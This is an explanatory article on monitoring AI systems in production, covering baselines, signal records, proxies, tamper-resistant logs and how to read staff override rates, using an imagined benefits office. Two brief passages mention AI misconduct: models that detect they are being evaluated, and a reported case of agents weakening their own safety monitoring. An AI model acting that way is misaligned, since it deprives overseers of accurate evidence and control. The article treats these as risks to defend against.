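# Monitoring AI systems in production: overrides, appeals, provenance, version changes and drift

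## What is production monitoring, and why is testing before release not enough?

Production monitoring means measuring an AI system while people use it for real work, to find out whether it still performs as it did when its operators approved it. In software, "production" means live operation, as opposed to development and testing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as collecting and analysing data from the running system to determine whether it continues to operate as expected. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a broader definition that covers any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial working operation. That includes a one-off study of how staff use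 a tool, or measurement during a pilot in a single branch.

Production monitoring covers the whole system, not just the model. The model is a mathematical function whose parameters come from training on data. The system also includes the data fed into the model, the software that runs it, the application in which people read its outputs, and the people and procedures that act on those outputs. The model is commonly a small part of the system, and a fault in any other part can spoil the result. Ordinary software monitoring, which tracks things like response times and error messages, misses many of these faults. Naveed and colleagues point out that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions become less accurate or less fair, which engineers call a silent failure.

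Monitoring is shared between providers, which develop AI models or systems and supply them to others, and deployers, which use them in their own work. The provider can inspect the model but often cannot see what happened to a given output afterwards. The deployer has the case files and complaints but may not be told when the provider changes the model or system. Participants in NIST's workshops called this "information asymmetry in monitoring".

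### A benefits office

An imaginary benefits office decides 2,500 claims a week. It has bought an AI assistant from a software company, so the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. For each claim, the assistant recommends granting or refusing it and cites supporting documents. A caseworker reads the recommendation, changes it if necessary, and signs the decision. Claimants who disagree can appeal.

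The assistant runs on a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model builds its answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability. On its own, it has no access to this week's claim file or the current benefit rules, so the software around it searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the claim and supplies them along with the question. This step is called retrieval. If a recommendation is wrong, the model may have misinterpreted the right passage or the search may have returned the wrong one, and a reader can't always tell which from the recommendation alone.

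To tell whether the assistant has got worse, the office needs a baseline, meaning the values that a measurement took during a reference period when the office judged the system to work acceptably. Providers often use the training data as their reference, but a deployer rarely has those data and will usually have to record a reference period of its own. This is easy to forget until something goes wrong. One question that participants brought to the NIST workshops was "Were performance baselines established?", and Rao and colleagues list setting baselines among the field's gaps.

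The office also needs ground truth, the correct answer against which to judge an output. Here, that is whether the claimant was entitled to the benefit. Naveed and colleagues note that such answers can arrive late or never, and that corrective action can remove them. In the benefits office, an appeal may take months, and a person who wrongly receives money has little reason to appeal. If a caseworker catches a wrong refusal before it goes out, no appeal will test it. Someone must also match each late answer to the output it concerns. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe how Amazon's monitoring service does this. The customer attaches an identifier to every request, and the service uses it to join the true outcome to the stored prediction when the outcome arrives.

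One way to avoid the wait is to have a senior caseworker re-examine a random sample of decisions each week. The error rate in the sample will differ by chance from the rate across all decisions, which is called sampling error. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 8% of claims and the senior caseworker checks 100. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2.7 percentage points here. In roughly 19 weeks out of 20, the measured rate will fall within two standard errors of the true rate, between about 3% and 13%. A rise from 6% one week to 11% the next may therefore be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, so checking 400 would narrow the range to about 5% to 11%.

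### What a test before release cannot cover

Testing before release is still worth doing because it catches plain defects with little effort and can supply the first baseline for monitoring. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review by much the same team, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) treat monitoring as an extension of testing into live operation, because no test suite can cover every situation a learned system will meet.

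Testing before release is not enough, partly because a language model's outputs vary. The model draws its words at random, so the same claim submitted twice can produce two different recommendations, and a test that runs each case once covers only one of many possible outputs. Repeating the test helps but takes more time and computing. Repetition does not help if models behave differently in use than under test. They may do so, because Rao and colleagues mention that models have in some instances detected that they were being evaluated.

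Inputs change too. Nigenda and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts demand for holiday rentals. If its developers trained it on data from before a pandemic, it would not predict accurately during one. In their second example, a lender trains a loan-approval model when interest rates are high, and then rates fall. Monthly payments shrink, so the same income now supports a larger loan, and the model refuses people whom the lender should accept. The correct decision has changed, even though the applicants may look the same as before. A change in the eligibility rules would cause the same problem for the benefits office.

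The parts around the model can also change. Somebody upstream switches a measurement from feet to inches, or from kilograms to grams, and the model keeps computing with numbers that now mean something else. Nigenda and colleagues also describe a financial institution that trained a model on data in which age was always present, then made the age field optional on its loan form without changing the model. In the benefits office, the equivalent might be a new version of the model from the provider, or a reorganised document library that the search software indexes badly. A test result describes one combination of components, so it becomes weaker evidence each time somebody replaces one of them.

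People also react to the system in ways that a laboratory test can do little to reproduce. Fraudsters adapt to whatever a fraud detector catches, which is why Nigenda and colleagues single out fraud, spam and phishing as settings where the relation between inputs and correct answers changes rapidly. Legitimate users adapt too. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way people change their behaviour because they use these systems. For example, a caseworker who has seen three hundred sound recommendations in a row may read the next one less closely. The office's decisions would then be worse, even though the assistant still performed as well as it did when it was approved.

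### NIST's map of the field

NIST published the report by Rao and colleagues in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a question. The right-hand column below applies them to the benefits office.

| Category | NIST's question | What the benefits office might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether recommendations match claimants' actual entitlement |
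| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Slow responses and failed document searches |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether caseworkers can follow and check the reasons |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Hidden instructions in a document that a claimant uploads |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether refusals meet the legal requirements for such decisions |
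| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether eligible people in some area have stopped claiming |

The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. For example, staff overrides are relevant to both functionality, because the recommendation may have been wrong, and human factors, because the caseworker may have misunderstood it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit within NIST, built the scheme from papers and workshops. Its staff began with 23 papers and followed citations and suggestions until they had 87. They also held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. The stated total is over 250, although these three figures add up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into categories and types of difficulty.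 The workshops produced notes rather than recordings, and the participants were not a random sample. The scheme is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but much weaker evidence of how common each difficulty is.

Practitioners broadly agreed that monitoring is necessary, but agreed little on how to do it. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". They found no trusted guidelines or standards for choosing methods and tools. On functionality, the category closest to the benefits office's main worry, participants were less troubled by what to measure than by how to measure it. They lacked reliable ground truth and had difficulty detecting gradual decline. On compliance, they were more uncertain about what to monitor. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which Rao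 and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the publication, calls AI monitoring "vast and fragmented", in contrast to the longer-established monitoring of cybersecurity and conventional software.

### How well has anyone tested the monitors?

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues examined the evidence on whether monitors themselves work. The team started from 7,186 search results and ended with 94 sources, of which 37 were academic publications and 57 were "gray" literature, meaning material outside journals and conferences, such as preprints and company websites. Sixteen of the 94 report on practitioners' habits and problems. The other 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and the review classifies them by the evidence they offer.

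| Evidence offered | Sources (of 78) |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

The 45 are mostly product websites. One vendor claims over 4,000 teams as customers, and another claims more than 10 billion monitored model outputs. These claims are evidence that people buy the products, but not that the products detect faults accurately or lead to better decisions. The figure of 45 is more striking because the review team excluded approaches that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that had no evidence of real-world deployment.

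Of the 24 offline or controlled evaluations, 22 ran a monitor against a stored dataset and two were user studies. The advantage of an offline test is that the tester knows the right answer. Nigenda and colleagues used a public dataset to check how often their alarm for bias between groups correctly went off or stayed silent. With about 200 records, the alarm was right more than 80% of the time in the clear-cut cases and slightly less often in an intermediate one. With about 2,000, it was almost always right. Smaller samples have more sampling error, so these results give a rough idea of how much data this type of monitor needs. They don't show how well the alarm would work when records are missing or answers arrive late.

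Industry teams carried out six of the nine live evaluations and academic teams three. The review names or cites four of them: a framework for using machine learning in public policy, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking attempts to circumvent a chatbot's safeguards, and two systems from the professional network LinkedIn. One of the LinkedIn systems, described in *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), computes daily statistics for each model's inputs and output scores, such as the average and the share of missing values. A neural network uses data from the previous 14 or 28 days and the day of the week to forecast each statistic's expected range. The software filters out unimportant deviations from the expected pattern and emails a report on the rest to the team that owns the model.

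LinkedIn ran the monitoring system AlerTiger on most of its production models for over a year. It identified several faults, and repairing them led to significant gains in business metrics. In a slide presentation, Xu (2023) describes how it caught a shift in the distribution of input data during a user interface migration, a change around the model that a test before release would miss. This evidence is stronger than most in the field because it connects alerts to repairs and repairs to benefits. However, the people who built the system also reported the results, and a list of the faults it caught doesn't show how many it missed.

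Another concern is that monitoring will slow the system down. After more than two years of production use at Amazon, Nigenda and colleagues reported that recording inputs and outputs changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. In their simulation of a model drifting over time, retraining the model when its error rose gave a clearly better balance of accuracy and cost than retraining it on a fixed schedule.

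The evidence is thinnest for systems like the benefits office's assistant. Of the 50 sources in the review that cover generative AI, which includes language models, 46 are gray literature and 33 are tool websites. Naveed and colleagues did not grade the quality of their sources or independently check the reported results, and vendors may have run tests that they never published. But a deployer choosing a product can rely only on public evidence, which for generative AI is mostly the seller's own claims. The review recommends testing monitors on past incidents or deliberately injected faults before relying on them. The benefits office could do this by swapping last year's rulebook into a test copy of its assistant and checking whether an alert goes off.

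## Which signals should be collected, and what should each record hold?

A signal is a quantity that an organisation computes repeatedly from a running system, such as the share of recommendations that caseworkers changed this week. The benefits office cannot judge from any single signal whether its assistant still works, because each signal covers only part of the system. Naveed and colleagues divide AI systems into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent software that plans steps and calls tools, the computing infrastructure, and the application in which people use the results. They found that monitoring concentrates on the model, and that none of their 94 sources covered all five layers. A fault can start in one layer and become visible only in another, so the office needs signals from several layers.

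| Signal | What it can show | How soon | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate: share of reviewed recommendations that staff change or reject | Staff disagree with the assistant | Days | New staff, new guidance, heavier workload |
| Review time: from opening a recommendation to signing | Whether staff had time to check | Days | Harder claims, interruptions |
| Appeal rate: share of appealable decisions that claimants contest | Claimants think decisions are wrong | Weeks | Clearer letters, better access to advice |
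| Reversal rate: share of appealed decisions that are overturned | Some decisions were wrong | Months | Who chooses to appeal, new evidence |
| Provenance completeness: share of outputs with a full record of sources and steps | Whether anyone can trace an output | Minutes | A logging fault, a new record format |
| Rule-check failures: results of fixed tests, such as whether a cited document exists | A specific defect | Seconds | A changed rule, a renamed document |
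| Judge scores: ratings by another AI model, the judge model | A possible fall in quality | Minutes | A new judge model or new instructions for it |
| Version identifiers | When a component changed | At once | A new label on an unchanged component |
| Input distribution: the mix of claims and documents | Claims differ from the baseline | Hours to days | Season, a publicity campaign |
| Output distribution: the mix of grants and refusals | Recommendations differ from the baseline | Hours to days | A real change in who applies |
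| Complaints | Problems that nobody thought to measure | Days to weeks | Press coverage, an easier complaints form |
| Confirmed outcomes | Whether the recommendation was right | Weeks to months, or never | Which cases the office follows up |

The last column matters because the same alert can have a harmless cause or a serious one. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping site that uses a model to predict which customers it will lose. A sudden drop in page visits by younger users triggers an alert. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, nobody needs to do anything. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If somebody has changed the format of the data feed, an engineer has to repair it. The engineer needs campaign dates and error logs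 to tell these causes apart, so the benefits office should keep a dated list of rule changes, staff training, publicity and software releases alongside its signals.

### One record, field by field

The office computes its signals from records of individual cases. In the invented record below, the assistant recommended granting a claim, the caseworker refused it, and the claimant won on appeal.

| Field | Entry |
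|---|---|
| Record format | Version 3 |
| Case identifier | C-48213, a code in place of the claimant's name |
| Time of recommendation | 2 March 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Segment | Housing support, northern region |
| Model | Requested: "assistant-large". Reported by the provider: "assistant-large-0212" |
| Settings | Randomness 0.2 |
| Instructions to the model | Version 14 |
| Retrieval index | Built 27 February 2026 |
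| Tools and other software | Savings calculator 2.1, case application 5.8 |
| Sources retrieved | Rulebook section 12, fingerprint 9f3a…; bank statement, fingerprint 71c0… |
| Tool call | Savings calculator: two balances sent, total of 5,200 returned, no error |
| Output | Grant, citing both sources |
| Rule checks (rule set 7) | Cited documents exist: pass. Cited rule in force: pass |
| Judge score (judge model 5) | 0.74 for support by the sources |
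| Reviewer | R-017, opened 10:02, signed 10:06 |
| Reviewer's action and reason | Changed to refusal: "savings above limit" |
| Appeal | Lodged 30 March, refusal overturned 8 June |
| Final outcome | Entitled. The caseworker had counted a compensation payment that the rules exclude |

The case identifier lets the office link entries from the provider, the search software and the appeals body. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the field's open problems.

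The assistant's original output has to stay in the record after the caseworker changes it. If the office kept only the signed decision, the successful appeal would look like the assistant's mistake, when in fact the caseworker had overridden a correct output. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard format in which the record must hold the original output, the new one, the time, the person's role or code, and the reason whenever staff override an automated output.

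A record can also hold the steps of a review. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) demonstrates this with software that proposes the cause of a machine fault and initially scores a faulty sensor at 0.91 and a faulty linkage at 0.84. The reviewer rejects one argument for the sensor, because a source excludes that serial number, and adds a note that replacing the sensor had not helped. The sensor's score falls to −1.02, and the reviewer approves the linkage as the cause. The record holds each action with its reason and the scores before and after, so a later reader can see which objections the reviewer raised and how far the scores moved.

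Five rows, from the model to the tools and other software, describe the system version, which is the combination of components in use at one time. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, links traceability to being able to verify from the logs that a running system conformed to the version placed on the market. A single product number would not be enough for the benefits office, because somebody can rebuild the retrieval index or edit the instructions without changing that number. The model has two entries because a provider may put a different model behind the same name. For this reason, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, records both the name requested and the name reported.

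The fingerprints, or hashes, are short strings computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes a word of rulebook section 12, its fingerprint changes, so the office can later check whether it has the text the model received. A fingerprint cannot recreate that text, so the office also needs an archive of old rulebooks. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the passages that reached the model rather than everything it could have searched. A list of the whole document library would not help explain why the assistant missed a rule.

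The record of a tool call should keep what the tool returned separate from the model's interpretation of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a tool's response as an observation and the model's statement about its meaning as an interpretation. If someone asks the model months later why it recommended a grant, the answer is neither of these, since the model may invent a plausible reason. Papers differ on whether to store the model's own account at all. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) leaves out the model's reasoning text because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. *Reasoning Provenance* keeps the agent's account but compares it with data that separate software captured during the same task. For the benefits office, the safer minimum is to record the sources, tool results and output.

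Some fields will be empty, and the record should show why, because "no appeal", "appeal pending", "withheld for privacy" and "never captured" affect rate calculations differently. Privacy limits will make some withholding unavoidable. Fields will also change, because organisations learn what they need only after a system is running, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, acknowledges. Each record should include a format version so that later readers can tell which fields existed at the time.

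### What a missing field costs

To calculate an override rate, an office needs to know how many recommendations caseworkers reviewed as well as how many they overrode. Suppose they overrode 150 one week and 225 the next. If they reviewed 2,500 claims each week, the override rate rose from 6% to 9%. If a rush of applications brought the second week's total to 3,750, the rate stayed at 6%. Software that writes a record only when somebody changes something will lose the number reviewed. Solozobov's format avoids this by requiring every record to state whether an override occurred, even if none did.

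Suppose the office reviewed 2,500 claims in each week, so the rate did rise to 9%, and the provider moved half of the second week's claims to a new model. A version field would let the office separate the two halves. It might find 75 overrides among the 1,250 claims on the old model, still 6%, and 150 among the 1,250 on the new one, or 12%. It would then have good reason to question the provider, after checking that the new model had not received harder claims. Without the field, the 225 overrides could equally reflect a general decline or a change in caseworkers' habits. The office cannot fill in the field later unless the provider kept its own record of which model handled each claim.

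Solozobov's minimum would leave the office in this position. The format's ten compulsory fields include the time, the output and whether an override occurred, but a model identifier is compulsory only in the two fuller tiers. The lightest tier is for systems that make decisions too fast to store everything, which is not the case for an office handling 2,500 claims a week. The paper reports no live trial of the format, only an estimate, based on published benchmarks, of whether existing logging systems could handle the load.

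### What to watch while the true outcome is pending

Until appeals and later checks arrive, the office must rely on proxies, which are signals it can observe now that tend to move with the errors it cannot yet see. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, sorts them into seven categories. The right-hand column gives Solozobov's rating of how well each detects a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, for instance when the same claim would now deserve a different decision than before.

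| Proxy | Main blind spot | Detects changed answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's scores | Scores can stay the same while the right answers change | No |
| Distribution of inputs | Same, and many input changes are harmless | No |
| The model's uncertainty | A model can remain confident when it is wrong | Weakly |
| Disagreement between models | Models can make the same mistake | Moderately |
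| Operations: overrides, complaints, review rates | Policy, season and staffing also move them | Moderately |
| Early outcomes, extrapolated to the rest | Cases that finish early may be unusual | Moderately |
| Approximate answers from rules or other data | Errors build up without regular checks against true outcomes | Moderately |

The ratings are Solozobov's judgement, and the paper tests only the top three categories. The test used 590,540 online shopping transactions over 182 days, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then altered the data for the next five 30-day periods. Adding random noise to three inputs moved the combined proxy score in all five periods, whether or not some labels were also changed. Relabelling fraud as legitimate, without adding noise, did not move the score in any period, even though it cut the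 recorded fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2%.

Neither result is strong evidence of how often such an alarm would work in practice. The zero was mathematically inevitable because the three proxies depend only on the inputs and the model, not on the labels, and a better threshold cannot change that. The perfect score came from comparing the altered data with an unaltered copy of the same period, which no live operator has. The alterations were also very large, with the index of input change reaching between 12.9 and 15.1 against an alarm threshold of 0.25.

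The limit matters a great deal to the benefits office because if a new law excluded redundancy payments from savings and nobody updated the assistant's rulebook, all three tested proxies could stay level while more of the refusals were wrong. Overrides might reveal this if caseworkers know the new law, and appeals might reveal it later. The senior caseworker's weekly random sample is the most dependable safeguard because it measures the errors directly.

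Solozobov also separates the completeness of the evidence from its reliability. Completeness is the share of decisions whose outcome the organisation has confirmed, which it can count exactly. Reliability is how accurately the evidence represents what it is supposed to measure, and without outcomes the organisation can only estimate it. Suppose that over 12 weeks the office decides 30,000 claims, re-examines 1,200 at random and completes appeals on 300 others. It has confirmed 1,500 outcomes, so completeness is 5%. That figure does not measure how closely the assistant's recent performance still matches its baseline.

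The paper then combines these two with freshness (how recent the confirmed outcomes are) and representativeness (how well the evidence covers current cases) in one score:

*S* = *A* × (0.2 × completeness + 0.3 × freshness + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × representativeness)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The multiplier *A* is 1 when completeness and reliability both reach set minimums, and shrinks in proportion when either falls short, so that fresh data cannot make up for missing outcomes. The paper sets the minimum for completeness at 0.6, so the office's completeness of 0.05 would cut its score by more than nine-tenths. That seems too harsh, because if the true error rate is 8%, a random sample of 1,200 will usually come within about 1.6 percentage points of it, which is quite good evidence. The formula accounts for how many outcomes the office has confirmed but not how it chose them. The office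 would do better to report completeness and reliability side by side instead of the combined score, with a note on how it selected the cases.

### Keeping logs and thresholds out of the system's reach

All these signals depend on records that the monitored system has not altered. If the assistant's software can edit its own log, a fault that causes a bad recommendation may also delete the evidence. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. A bug or an overly broad permission could do the same damage in a much simpler system.

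The straightforward precaution is to have separate software write the log to storage that the assistant cannot change. The ISO/IEC draft allows both the logging software and the storage to be outside the AI system. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, logging runs as an extension that the agent under study cannot access. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that neither the ISO/IEC draft nor its European counterpart was final, but an office can separate these permissions without waiting for the final versions.

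Fingerprints can then reveal tampering if the records form a hash chain, in which each new record includes the fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old record breaks the link to the next, so Solozobov's format adds appeals and outcomes as new, linked records and leaves the original untouched. However, somebody who controls the whole log can change a record and recompute every fingerprint from there on, and a record that was false when the software wrote it will pass every check. The office can make recomputation detectable by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor each day. It should also compare the number of records with the number of claims decided, because a log that has stopped growing produces no alerts.

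Alert thresholds need the same protection. Raising the limit for the override rate from 9% to 15% would silence an alert without changing any records. The assistant should not have permission to change these settings, and neither should a caseworker or manager acting alone. Each change should have its own entry with the old value, the new value, the person responsible and the reason.

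## What does it mean when staff override the system more or less often?

When the override rate rises in the benefits office, caseworkers are changing or rejecting a larger share of the recommendations they review. The assistant may be making more mistakes, or caseworkers may be catching more of the mistakes it always made, or rejecting more recommendations that were right. The rate also depends on what the office counts as an override.

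Suppose caseworkers review 2,500 claims in a week and override the system's recommendation on 200 of them, or 8%. If the office starts letting 1,000 simple claims through without review, the same 200 overrides become 13% of the 1,500 claims still reviewed, although nobody's judgement has changed.

Much of the field evidence on overrides comes from hospital software that interrupts clinicians with alerts, and it shows that the override rate depends heavily on what is counted. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, or 59.6%. They responded to another 182 by asking for a reminder at the next visit, and excluding those alerts from the total raises the rate to 69.9%. But in 650 of the 742 overrides, the clinician's stated reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review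 the chart or talk to the patient. In those cases, clinicians were postponing a decision more than disagreeing with the alert. Excluding them leaves 92 overrides, or 7.4% of all alerts.

An overall override rate can also hide large differences between segments. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drug. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. If more of the alerts had come from rheumatology, the overall rate would have risen without any clinician changing their habits.

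### Rewording an output or replacing the decision

A caseworker can change an assistant's refusal letter by softening its tone or by turning the refusal into a grant. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a way to record which kind of change was made. CHAP is Brightbeam AI's draft open standard for logging work that people and AI agents do together. Its override record resembles the one in Solozobov's format but adds the exact changes and any relevant policies. An optional field, intent_preserved, is true if the person kept the decision and improved how the draft expressed it, and false if the person substituted a different decision.

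In one of the paper's examples, an agent drafts an explanation of an insurance decision. The reviewer adds a missing policy detail but keeps the decision, so the field is true. Many such overrides suggest that the agent decides correctly but explains badly, perhaps because of an unclear template, while many substitutions suggest that it decides wrongly, perhaps because the policy is ambiguous.

If 120 of the benefits office's 200 overrides only reworded a letter, caseworkers replaced the decision in 80 cases, or 3.2% of claims. Some changes are harder to classify, such as when a caseworker keeps a refusal but changes the ground from excess savings to residence. The outcome stays the same, but the claimant would have to dispute a different ground. CHAP leaves such choices to its users. The office could sensibly count any change to the outcome, the amount or the legal ground as a replacement.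 Software can detect the first two by comparing the versions, so caseworkers would only have to mark changes of ground.

Shahid and colleagues also warn against assuming that overrides are correct, because reviewers can be biased, rushed or inconsistent. In the rest of this section, an override means that staff replaced the system's decision.

### How one rate can hide very different numbers of errors

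Three quantities determine the override rate:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + share of correct outputs × share wrongly overridden

The override rate is *O* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the error rate, *c* is the share of errors caught and *w* is the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden. The table compares two invented weeks in the benefits office, each with 2,500 claims. By June the assistant makes twice as many errors and caseworkers catch a smaller share of them.

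| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 250 (10% of claims) | 500 (20% of claims) |
| Errors caught | 155 (62% of errors) | 160 (32% of errors) |
| Correct recommendations wrongly overridden | 45 (2% of correct ones) | 40 (2% of correct ones) |
| **Total overrides** | **200 (8% of claims)** | **200 (8% of claims)** |
| Errors not caught | 95 (3.8% of claims) | 340 (13.6% of claims) |

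The override rate was 8% in both the January and June weeks, but the number of uncaught errors more than tripled. About 4% of the recommendations caseworkers accepted were wrong in January, compared with 15% in June. Checking only the overrides would miss this problem. June would look slightly better, because caseworkers were right in 160 of their 200 overrides, up from 155 of 200 in January.

A rising rate is just as ambiguous. Starting from January's figures, the rate would reach about 12% if the assistant's error rate rose to 17%, if caseworkers caught all the original errors, or if they wrongly overrode 6% of correct recommendations instead of 2%. The formula simplifies by assuming that each recommendation is either right or wrong and that a caseworker who rejects a wrong one replaces it with the right one.

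### Finding out how many errors reviewers catch

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. The office can do this with seeded cases, which are cases with known answers that it places in the review queue. It could take old claims with settled outcomes, change the names, attach wrong recommendations and mix them into the week's work. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) calls this mystery shopping in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also lists it as an option in its guidance, *Human review*.

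Airport security has a well-developed test of this kind, called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and shows screeners immediately whether they caught or missed them, so the test also trains them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the method in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

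Suppose the benefits office plants 50 wrong recommendations in June and caseworkers catch 16, or 32%. Sampling error puts the true share between about 19% and 45%, which is enough to rule out January's 62%. Planting correct recommendations gives an estimate of *w* in the same way. The office can then rearrange the formula to estimate the assistant's error rate:

*e* = (*O* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

For June this gives an estimated error rate of (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.32 − 0.02), or 20%. The estimate is sensitive to *w*, which is small and therefore hard to measure precisely. If *w* were 4% instead of 2%, the estimate would drop to 14%.

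Seeded cases stop working if reviewers learn to recognise them, for instance because the dates look odd or the planted mistakes are cruder than real ones. If June's caseworkers caught 90% of seeded errors but only 32% of real ones, the formula would give an error rate below 7%. The office would conclude that fewer than 1% of its decisions contained an uncaught error, when the true figure was 13.6%. Copying the planted errors from real past mistakes makes them harder to recognise, but seeded cases still only test for types of error that somebody thought to plant. The office must also make sure that no seeded case leads to a payment or a letter.

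An independent second review can catch errors that nobody anticipated. The senior caseworker's weekly sample should include accepted recommendations, since that is where January and June differ. To avoid being biased by earlier answers, the senior caseworker should judge each claim before seeing the assistant's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. The EDPS describes this as a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people assess a case without knowing each other's conclusions.

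*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* gives a practical design for reviewing overrides. The researchers sampled 300 overridden alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, 200 of them from prescribers who overrode often. The reviewers did not know any prescriber's override rate. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers who agree can still both be wrong, and reviewing only overrides cannot reveal errors that people accepted.

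The office can also have caseworkers record their own decision on a claim before they see the recommendation. It can then count how often they switch to the assistant's answer and use second review to check whether they were right to switch. This takes extra time, so the office would probably do it only on a sample of claims.

Review time is much easier to collect, but it is mainly useful for spotting reviews that were too short. A caseworker who signs a 12-page claim after ten seconds cannot have read it, but a 20-minute review was not necessarily careful, since the caseworker may have been on the phone. AP says there is no ideal review time because it depends on the context, and suggests estimating how long a process needs by running through it several times with the staff who do the work.

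Differences between reviewers are informative if the office assigns claims at random. Otherwise, a caseworker with a high override rate may just be receiving harder claims. Differences can also arise by chance. If 50 caseworkers each handle 50 claims a week and each overrides 8% on average, at least one of them will record no overrides in slightly more than half of weeks. AP also warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to challenge the algorithm, so a manager who reprimands people over a single week's figures could damage the oversight the office is trying to measure.

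Finally, the office can check whether overrides turned out to be right. The evidence is incomplete, because people will appeal overrides that turned a grant into a refusal far more often than those that turned a refusal into a grant.

### What happens when people override real systems

Courts face a similar gap when they evaluate bail decisions, because they can observe whether a released defendant returns for trial but not whether a detained one would have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to address this and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made override decisions no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. If someone overrides at random, *c* equals *w* and the formula reduces to *O* = *w*, so their override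 rate carries no information about the algorithm's errors.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, helped by software that gives each call a risk score from 1 to 20. The software marks the highest-risk calls as mandatory to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how staff responded to these real errors, using data on 11,802 referrals.

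Staff investigated 66% of the calls that the software showed as mandatory to investigate, so they overrode the label about a third of the time. When the label was wrong, they overrode it 43% of the time. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The results supported their judgment, since more than half of the underscored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

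This is good evidence that experienced staff can catch errors in real work, though they still investigated most of the families whom the software had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from the one the model should have produced, whether or not it was accurate about the child. Staff could see the underlying records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired after it was introduced would do as well.

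Clinical alerts produce much higher override rates. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. This is partly because an alert questions a prescription the doctor has already chosen, so overriding it means carrying on as planned, whereas in the benefits office accepting the recommendation takes no effort.

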